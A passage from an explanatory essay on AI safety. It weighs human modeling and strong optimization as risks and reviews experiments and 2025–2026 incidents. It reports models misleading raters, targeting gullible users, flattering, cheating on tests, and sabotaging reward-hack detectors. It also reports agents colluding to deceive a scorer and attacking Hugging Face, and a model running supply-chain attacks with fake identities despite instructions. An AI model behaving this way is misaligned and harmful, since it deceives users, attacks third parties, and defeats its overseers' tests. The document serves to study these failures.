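But a system that models people may also design better transit, because it can account for how much passengers hate changing trains. If this raised the share of good designs from 10% to 40%, half of the approved designs would be good again. So human modeling makes approval weaker evidence of quality, but does not necessarily leave the city with a worse transit system.

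Leaving out human models does not completely remove the problem either. Developers reject designs they can see are flawed, adjust the system and try again, which gradually selects for systems whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only occasionally, between versions of the system. In RLHF, however, it acts throughout training.

### How close modeling is to manipulation

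Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a system with accurate models of people is only a small change away from one that uses those models to manipulate them, and that an ordinary programming error might be enough to make that change. A system that understood psychology well could predict which mistakes its overseers tend to make and which loopholes they would overlook. If an error left a system pursuing the wrong goal without limit, they would rather the goal concerned abstract puzzles than human wishes. A sign error could cause a system with an exact model of what people want to pursue the opposite.

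They mention other dangers that are harder to assess. If an AI cares about what people value, somebody could extort it by threatening those things. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, so running it could be seriously wrong. They also think that a system built to predict people is slightly more likely to develop parts that pursue their own goals, because people pursue goals.

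By 2021 Garrabrant had come to think that the difficulty of oversight was a stronger reason to avoid human modeling. To keep a system safe, overseers need to look inside it and tell acceptable thinking from unacceptable thinking. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work they might learn to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of telling a very intelligent system that models its overseer to help from one that does so to manipulate. A ban on all detailed thinking about people might therefore be enforceable even if a ban on manipulation is not.

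Rohin Shah, first author of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, debated this with Garrabrant that year. He agreed that manipulation is harder to detect when a system's work already involves people. But he thought that how much a system models people depends largely on its task, and less on how it is trained. A physics system needs to know little about people, while a system that sells things needs to know a lot. Shah was happy to steer AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but did not think this required building it differently.

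Garrabrant replied that the training method matters if people judge the system's reasoning as well as its results. A physics system can learn from correct and incorrect answers without learning much about the people who check them. If they also grade how it reached its answers, it will learn what kind of reasoning they like. Shah conceded that he had not appreciated this. He roughly guessed that grading the reasoning might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, but a sales system's by only about 1%.

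He still wanted people to grade the reasoning, because a system that learns from results alone might reach its answers in ways that nobody intended or understands. Grading the reasoning could add more safety than the extra human modeling takes away. Garrabrant thought the two dangers were of different kinds and did not claim to know which was greater. He wanted researchers to work on both, partly because he was pessimistic about every plan he had seen.

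Shah also doubted that keeping a system ignorant of people would protect anyone for long. He accepted that a system only somewhat smarter than people could hardly plan a successful betrayal if it knew nothing about them. But he thought a much smarter system with its own goals would probably want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the people who control them, and that it might learn very fast.

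If Shah is right about tasks, RLHF is a minor cause of human modeling in commercial assistants. People use assistants to write letters, get advice and prepare for disputes with landlords, and an assistant that couldn't model people would be bad at these tasks. A developer could therefore replace every human rating with automatic scoring and still be far from building a behaviorist genie.

### Christiano's doubt about the price

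In a comment on Arbital's account of the behaviorist genie, Paul Christiano predicted that nobody would accept such a loss of usefulness. He also doubted that the restriction would make AI much safer. He found it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about them. He thought such an AI would have something deeply wrong with it that would probably cause trouble in some other way, even if the AI never modeled a mind.

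Christiano's point is strongest for an AI that already wants to escape control, because not understanding people would take away only one of its methods, but it is weaker for an AI with milder faults. Today's assistants are arguably close to the state he found hard to imagine. They mostly do what people ask, but sometimes go wrong in ways that depend on knowing what a particular user wants to hear.

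In an exchange on Arbital, Christiano argued that an AI cannot really carry out instructions without predicting its user well. An order to do no harm, for instance, is of little use if the AI cannot predict what the user would consider harmful. Yudkowsky replied that some tasks require much less prediction. A cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-run effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would only have to limit its side effects and report the large ones.

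Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how bad it would be for an AI to misjudge people. Christiano thought an AI acting on its best guess about the user's instructions would sometimes do things the user did not quite want, but would be unlikely to guess that the user wanted to die. Avoiding that error, he thought, would not take great insight into human values. Yudkowsky expected the danger to come from some other pressure in the system, which might drive a search for a proposal that the user would approve by mistake. The AI would then predict the user's approval correctly, and the proposal would kill the user.

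Christiano had already granted that something might go wrong if an AI optimized its plans to avoid being classed as objectionable, "which seems like it should never ever happen". RLHF, which he helped to invent, comes fairly close to this. It adjusts the whole model until its outputs score well on predicted approval, though it doesn't search through plans one at a time. So although the two men disagreed about the danger of modeling people, both saw a danger in combining such modeling with a search for people's approval.

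### Vague instructions

Human modeling also makes AI safer in some ways. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that people who try to specify a task fully usually leave out something important, and that nobody knows how to turn a vague request into a correct specification without modeling the person who made it. For example, someone who asks an assistant to free up space on a laptop does not want it to delete the family photographs, and the assistant needs a rough idea of what people value to know this. Even the transit problem contains information about people, since they will ride the trains.

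Early experiments give this reply some support. CHAI's *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish “Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them”* (2019) describes work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, in which AI agents had to cooperate with people in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. Such agents can be trained by playing with copies of themselves, but the researchers found that it was important to model people, and that even a naive model of a human partner brought a significant improvement. This is also encouraging for the behaviorist genie, which was meant to have simple models of people. But cooperating in a kitchen game requires much less understanding of people than giving advice about a divorce.

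Modeling people probably helps prevent misuse too. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they worked for security firms. An assistant with little grasp of why people lie would be even easier to deceive, and it could not recognize a user in distress. Any harm that human modeling prevents this way offsets some of the risk it adds.

### Raters who accept wrong answers

These arguments leave open how much harm comes from knowledge about people and how much from training that rewards their approval. Two experiments from 2024 help separate these effects. Their models were tiny by today's standards, so the results are outdated as evidence of what models can do, but the experiments tested a mechanism that developers still use.

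Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed people outputs from language models before and after RLHF and asked whether each output was correct. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a second model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Both models had about 7 billion parameters. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Nobody told the judges which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

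The researchers tried three training signals. Two were reward models for the question task. One was trained on general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgments of similar answers. The third signal, for programming, rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

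| Training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The figures for wrong outputs cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise. With the second training signal, people's overall error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

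The trained models had become better at appearing correct. On the questions, they invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. The students worked slightly harder on the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests.

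Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for correct outputs. These models improved at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. All the versions for a given task began with the same knowledge of people, so the difference came from what the training rewarded. This is evidence that optimizing for approval caused most of the harm.

It's less clear that the models needed to understand people. The programming reward came from two simple tests that stood in for human judgments. An AI that knew nothing about people could have learned to write programs that pass simple tests and fail hard ones. Inventing persuasive statistics probably takes some knowledge of what readers believe, but every version of the model had that knowledge, so the experiment cannot show how much it contributed.

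The time limits also matter. The passages had about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around fifteen minutes to read, and people with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But ordinary users of an assistant are often in a hurry too, and they rarely get paid for noticing its mistakes.

Another result supports Garrabrant's pessimism about looking inside a system. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed programs whenever it saw a certain cue, and others had built a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, that detected this behavior almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues adapted the probe and tested it on the model that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people, where it did little better than guessing. They tested one method on one small model, so this doesn't show that detection is hopeless, but a method that detects deliberately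 planted deception may fail when the deception arises by accident.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge a given answer, but ordinary users tell it about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a developer trains a model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

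The researchers started with a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and had other language models play the users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool always failed, out of the user's sight. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist and wanted it to endorse things like drug use or violence. When all of these users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds of training.

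Most real people would not reward that, so the researchers made the large majority of the simulated users give sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these users often said or implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers left gullibility out of the descriptions.

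Human modeling was essential to this result. Suppose a model earns one point for each satisfied user, and 2 users in 100 want encouragement while 98 want honest advice. Encouraging everyone earns 2 points and being honest with everyone earns 98, so a model that could not tell its users apart would learn to be honest. Only a model that can tell them apart can earn all 100. The feedback rewarded manipulating the 2 users, and the ability to model people let the model do so without losing the points from the other 98.

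The obvious safeguards did not work well. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of them, which is harder to notice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. When 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared.

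The main weakness is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues admit that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, especially in a setting where users always enjoyed the harmful thing the model had talked them into. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback. They also found similar behavior in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. When they trained over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not grow much, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow manipulation over months.

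The contrast with paid raters suggests that a developer could partly replace the lost restriction by keeping the model from learning anything about the person who will rate it. The model could then exploit only weaknesses that most raters share. But Wen and colleagues' raters were also anonymous to the model, and it still misled them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that paper appeared, a similar problem arose in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, praising bad ideas and validating users' doubts and anger.

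OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and early users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's own testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.

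The episode is again evidence about human modeling combined with optimization for approval. GPT-4o presumably contained about as much knowledge of people on April 24 as on April 26, and OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the earlier version, without reducing that knowledge. The evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and could not determine precisely which changes caused the problem.

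The update also shows that substitute safeguards for human modeling can work quickly when people notice the problem. Users complained within days because the flattery was so crude. A model that flattered only the 2% of users who wanted it would have caused far fewer complaints.

### Models that recognize a test

An assistant may also model the people who evaluate it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model seem safer than it is. This is another case of the transit problem, in which the judge is the safety tester.

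In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to scheme. They taught the models to read and reason about written principles against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for its smaller o4-mini.

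Part of that improvement may not have been real. After the training, the models' reasoning more often included remarks that they were probably in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to include such a remark, the models took fewer covert actions, and when they altered it to state that the situation was real, the models took more. So recognizing the test caused some of the good behavior, though probably not all of it, because covert actions fell so much after the training.

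Anthropic tried a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released the same month. The model said it suspected a test in roughly 13% of the conversations produced by an automated auditing program. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This is a modest success for looking inside a model, and it counts against Garrabrant's pessimism. But the researchers knew roughly what to look for, which would not be true of every kind of manipulation.

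Of all these results, evaluation awareness comes closest to showing the effects of modeling alone. A model can recognize a test without having been rewarded for pleasing evaluators, because a company's secrets are suspiciously easy to find or the story resembles published tests described in its training data. Recognizing these signs takes knowledge of AI research as much as of human psychology, so a narrow assistant might lack it too. The model's better behavior after it recognizes a test may come from learning in training that good conduct is rewarded when somebody is grading, or from imitating what people write about AI in tests.

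The risk from dropping the restriction on human modeling extends beyond manipulation. If a model recognizes when it is being tested for its ability to help with weapons or hacking and performs differently, developers may also underestimate the danger from dropping the other two restrictions.

### Persuasion and fraud

The harms so far have been mostly misalignment, or something close to it, because neither developers nor users wanted a model that lies about bookings. But a person can also deliberately misuse an assistant's knowledge of people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

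For anyone concerned about misuse, the donations are more worrying than the changes in opinion. Surveyed opinions may change back within a week, but donated money is usually not recovered, and the skills used to raise money for a real charity would work just as well for a fake one.

Such persuasion doesn't seem to depend much on knowing the individual. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues reported a much larger study of political persuasion, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the person had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

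So persuasion too involves both modeling and optimization. A model needs information about which kinds of argument generally persuade people, and training it to persuade makes it considerably better at using that information. Whether this weakens or supports the misalignment ranking depends on which dropped restriction is held responsible. A limit on modeling individuals would have prevented little of this persuasion, but the behaviorist genie would probably have persuaded people poorly however much training it received.

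Losses from misuse could be large. Of the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, more than $6.5 billion came from investment fraud, which relies mainly on persuasion. Nobody has measured how much of this AI caused. But if AI makes such fraud easier, the harm comes mainly from dropping the limit on human modeling, since a swindler doesn't need to know any network security. Attributing all cybercrime to the loss of the limit on narrow capability would therefore overstate that restriction's value. When a phishing email leads to a break-in, the loss of each restriction is partly responsible.

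Safeguards against this kind of misuse also have less information to act on. A classifier can look for requests for certain details about dangerous viruses, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for them. But a fraudulent fundraising letter may be identical to an honest one except that the charity does not exist, and the assistant usually has no way to check. Banks and police can still stop some of the fraud, for example by delaying a suspicious payment, whichever assistant the swindler used.

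## Stronger optimization: the theory and the record of trained assistants

In the experiments on human modeling, the models already knew about people before RLHF began, and much of the harm came from training them to win approval. Mild optimization is the restriction that directly addresses this kind of pressure. A few mathematical results show how much more likely a bad outcome can become as a system searches harder for a high score. Records since 2025 also show commercial models making great efforts to get high scores.

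### Why a modest goal does not limit effort

An AI told to paint one car pink can always do more to make sure it has succeeded. Suppose it scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. If it maximizes its expected score, it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. It might repaint the car, then guard it, then paint ten spares in case its camera is faulty. Each step raises the chance of success by less than the one before, but the AI takes every step that raises it at all. If using more energy always makes success slightly more likely, the AI uses all the energy it can get.

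An obvious remedy, letting the AI accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success, allows it to stop early but doesn't require it to. The threshold rules out plans that are too likely to fail, but it doesn't rule out extreme ones. A plan that turns a whole city into paint shops and succeeds with probability 0.99999999 would qualify. So would building a second AI that maximizes, which could even be the easiest way to get the job done.

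### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a better rule in 2015, called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a distribution over actions that people have some reason to trust, such as how likely a person is to take each action. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. It imitates the person when q = 1 and turns into a maximizer as q shrinks towards 0.

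The guarantee is easy to derive. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so once the others are gone, each remaining probability must be divided by q to make the total 1 again:

*Chance of picking a = p(a) ÷ q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 if it is not*

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Adding up all the actions that would lead to a bad outcome gives the same limit for the outcome itself:

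*Chance of a bad outcome ≤ its chance under the trusted distribution ÷ q*

If q is 0.01 and the trusted distribution leads to a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in ten thousand. It reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions score in the top 1%. The limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are disastrous, or why.

No rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. To keep the guarantee against every possible hidden cost, a rule may not give any action a probability above p(a) ÷ q, so the best rule gives the highest-scoring actions exactly that probability. A comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, treats this result as the important part of Taylor's work. Someone who can describe a safe way of acting, but knows nothing about the costs of departing from it, might as well quantilize.

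The guarantee is most useful when an unusual action could turn out much worse than its score suggests, but not much better. *When to use quantilization* also covers the other cases. If the hidden losses can be modest at most, maximizing may be better. If ordinary human actions have huge hidden benefits as well as huge hidden harms, a quantilizer could lose the benefits and keep the harms, and only plain imitation still has a guarantee.

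MIRI also warned that quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions in a row. If a system quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 1/8, a particular pair of actions can become up to 64 times as likely. If it quantilizes the pair as a single decision, the limit is 8 times. Over twenty separate decisions, the limit exceeds a billion billion, which is too high to offer any protection. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps in one run, so it would have to quantilize over whole runs.

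### Picking the best of n answers

Developers already use best-of-n sampling, which is similar to a quantilizer. The model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The selected answer can be bad only if at least one of the n was bad, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single answer. Picking the best of 100 therefore has the same worst-case limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

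Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give an exact formula for the case where no two answers tie:

*Chance of selecting answer y = F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ*

F(y) is the chance that a random answer scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower, so F(y) − G(y) is the original chance of getting y. Since neither F(y) nor G(y) exceeds 1, F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ is at most n times F(y) − G(y), which gives the factor of n for each individual answer.

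The limit applies to rare disasters, but the quality of ordinary answers can still suffer. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true quality of the selected answer can rise as n grows, then fall once n passes a threshold. With more answers to choose from, the selected one is more likely to have a reward-model score higher than it deserves.

Reinforcement learning without restrictions has no such limit on how much more likely an output can become. It repeatedly raises the probability of high-scoring outputs, so an output that the base model (the model before this training) produces once in a million attempts could become the one the trained model nearly always produces.

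Reinforcement learning and picking the best of many samples give very different results when a task is broken. Suppose no honest answer can pass the automatic check, and the base model passes by cheating once in 1,000 attempts. Picking the best of 100 attempts then selects a cheat about 9.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the same task rewards only cheating, so after enough rounds the model might cheat almost every time.

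### Penalties for leaving the base model

Developers often restrain reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the base model, usually measured by KL divergence. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier each of the trained model's outputs is than it was under the base model, then average over those outputs. The result is in nats. If the divergence is finite, the trained model cannot produce any output that was impossible for the base model.

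But limiting an average is a weaker constraint than limiting a maximum. With divergence limited to 10 nats, training can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to about 76%. A quantilizer with the same divergence (q of about 1/22,000) can raise it to only about 2%.

| Method | Highest chance of an outcome that started at one in a million |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
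| Best of 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Training with a limit of 10 nats | About 3 in 4 |
| Training with no limit | Almost certain |

People may trust the humans whose writing a base model learned to predict, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the model only approximates them. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor cannot rule out everything those humans would never do, so it gives such behavior some probability. Simple behavior should be especially hard to rule out. Reinforcement learning can find this unlikely behavior and make it more likely.

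For an idealized predictor, Cohen and colleagues prove that as soon as something unprecedented happens, a policy can earn nearly the maximum score with only a small total KL divergence from the predictor. The size of that divergence depends on how complicated the event and the scoring rule are to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and there are so many of these that the safe limit on KL divergence rises extremely slowly.

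They also ran an experiment with two copies of Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive the replies sounded from the other, which played a student. The researchers limited the teacher to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Going silent used much of the limit at the start, but staying silent used almost none. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version about 89%.

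A rude teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe, and no real system matches the idealized predictor in the proof. Cohen and colleagues say that today's models are too weak to show the full failure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) uses a different argument to show that a KL penalty can also fail when a reward model enormously overrates a few outputs. So a KL penalty probably helps in ordinary use, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that mild optimization would.

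### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing by a route the designers did not intend. It would be a fairly minor problem if a model that cheated on programming tests did nothing worse. In an experiment published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real training tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

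Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that training had never rewarded. It reasoned about hiding its aims from its developers and cooperated with fictional criminals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12% of runs. RLHF on ordinary conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but it kept misbehaving when working as an agent.

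One of the most effective remedies was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. So the wider misconduct seems to have come more from what the model learned about itself by breaking a rule than from the high scores. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether optimization pressure causes misalignment, though the experiment made cheating easier than it would normally be.

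Publicly available models also cheat. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate, rather than the 80% AISI used. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. Counting it as failure, which is METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Reward hacking therefore makes a model harder to assess even when the cheating does no harm.

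The UK's AISI found the same behavior in every model it tested, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Each model tried to cheat on AISI's hacking exercises at least some of the time, by doing something out of scope or expressly forbidden. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When the testers questioned them afterwards, the models often failed to admit it and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

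### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident so far also began as a test. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. An agent passes an exercise by breaking into a program and retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Some agents ran on Sol and others on an internal model that OpenAI called highly persistent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

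ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally made some exercises impossible, because the flaw that the agents had to use did not let anyone in. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another's activity and set up a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without breaking in. But they had read a paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had gotten the flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together to deceive the scorer. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances to get information for the others. On July 11 this work led to an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models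 and datasets.

OpenAI initially reported that the agents' goal was to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main goal was to find out how the scorer worked, which makes sense because the agents could already produce the flags. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were worried about, so the simple cheat would have worked on the first day.

As in the pink car example, a bounded goal did not limit the agents' effort. Each agent had a small task with a clear end, but it kept working long after it had the flag because it was unsure whether its result would count. The cases differ somewhat, because these agents expected to fail the check and were not just pursuing a marginal improvement.

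Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also quotes one that refused after reasoning that another agent's activity was malicious. So the models were capable of this judgment, but most of them failed to act on it.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and had to let the company remove non-public information. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not study the earlier training runs, so they could not trace the agents' persistence to its source. Reinforcement learning that rewards an agent only for finishing would be a natural explanation, but this is a guess. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants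 companies to investigate such causes, and that it has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major developers.

### Unrequested attacks by Astra

AISI also had an incident when it ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to win approval for it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on.

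In September AISI reported how often OpenAI's models do this in a simulation (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

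Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the testers had given Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, and that Astra then proposed the attack on its own. It justified its actions by claiming that they were harmless or that nobody had forbidden them.

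The figures count completed attacks, and Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so they do not show that Astra is nearly five times as willing to attack. If both models began an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, the results would be the same. But AISI reports that Astra carried out several kinds of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate, so greater skill is probably not the whole explanation. The models may also have noticed that the environment was simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of the test.

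OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model and describes a new test, based on lessons from the Hugging Face incident, that measures whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the public product's safeguards, Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* also finds Astra significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or get around controls in realistic work settings.

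In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic on the forum LessWrong observes that Astra's improvement is total in tests that resemble the Hugging Face incident, but only two- to threefold in realistic work. The critic takes this as a sign that OpenAI trained away one known failure and left the cause in place. The critic also cites a simulation of people using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Serious cases, defined as those a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, were roughly half as common with Astra as with Sol. Less serious cases were almost exactly as common. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* similarly criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out independent findings that make Astra look less well behaved.

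Halving the rate of serious misbehavior is still a real gain, and the critic's explanation is not the only possible one. Astra may understand instructions better in general but have a separate weakness to the kind of attack AISI simulated. But the contrast between 0% and 29.2% shows how poorly results on one test can predict results on another.

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Holding back a finished model is costly, so the decision suggests OpenAI took the problem seriously. But the delay was short. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said it had launched the model with stricter safeguards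 against high-risk requests for help with hacking. Those safeguards address misuse, and do less about a model that exceeds its instructions when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

### Broken tests and low risk ratings

Many of these incidents began with a human mistake. The Hugging Face agents had unsolvable exercises. In AISI's live incident, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. But OpenAI points out that nobody told the agents how they could use the open internet, and AISI thinks this may have contributed. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gotten into three organizations' systems after somebody misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. If an agent attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of an exercise, Shah and colleagues would class that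 as a mistake rather than misalignment.

This reply works better for some incidents than for others, and it doesn't excuse agents that recognized an attack as out of scope, or Astra's attacks under the rewritten instructions. Ordinary work also includes many impossible tasks and vague orders. If a customer asks an agent to update a database but forgets to supply the password, the agent should report the problem instead of looking for another way in. But attacking something is part of a hacking exercise, so the rates in these tests are probably much higher than they would be for an agent preparing a budget.

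AISI had also switched off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks, so its 29.2% figure is evidence of how much safety is lost without them. AISI expects that developers may also need sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring, but warns that these could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

A second reply is that the risk of a catastrophe remains low. In its first sabotage risk report, published in October 2025, Anthropic judged that there was a very low, though not negligible, risk that Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions would contribute to one. That rating predates the incidents of 2026, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. METR, writing more recently about Sol, thinks that limited ability is the main constraint on the danger of losing control of current models, and that alignment will matter more as ability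 grows.

METR found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because the model misbehaved openly, OpenAI's monitoring caught it, and OpenAI told METR about it. Worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power, would presumably have come to light too. METR partly credits OpenAI's policy of not training the model on what its written reasoning looks like, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions.

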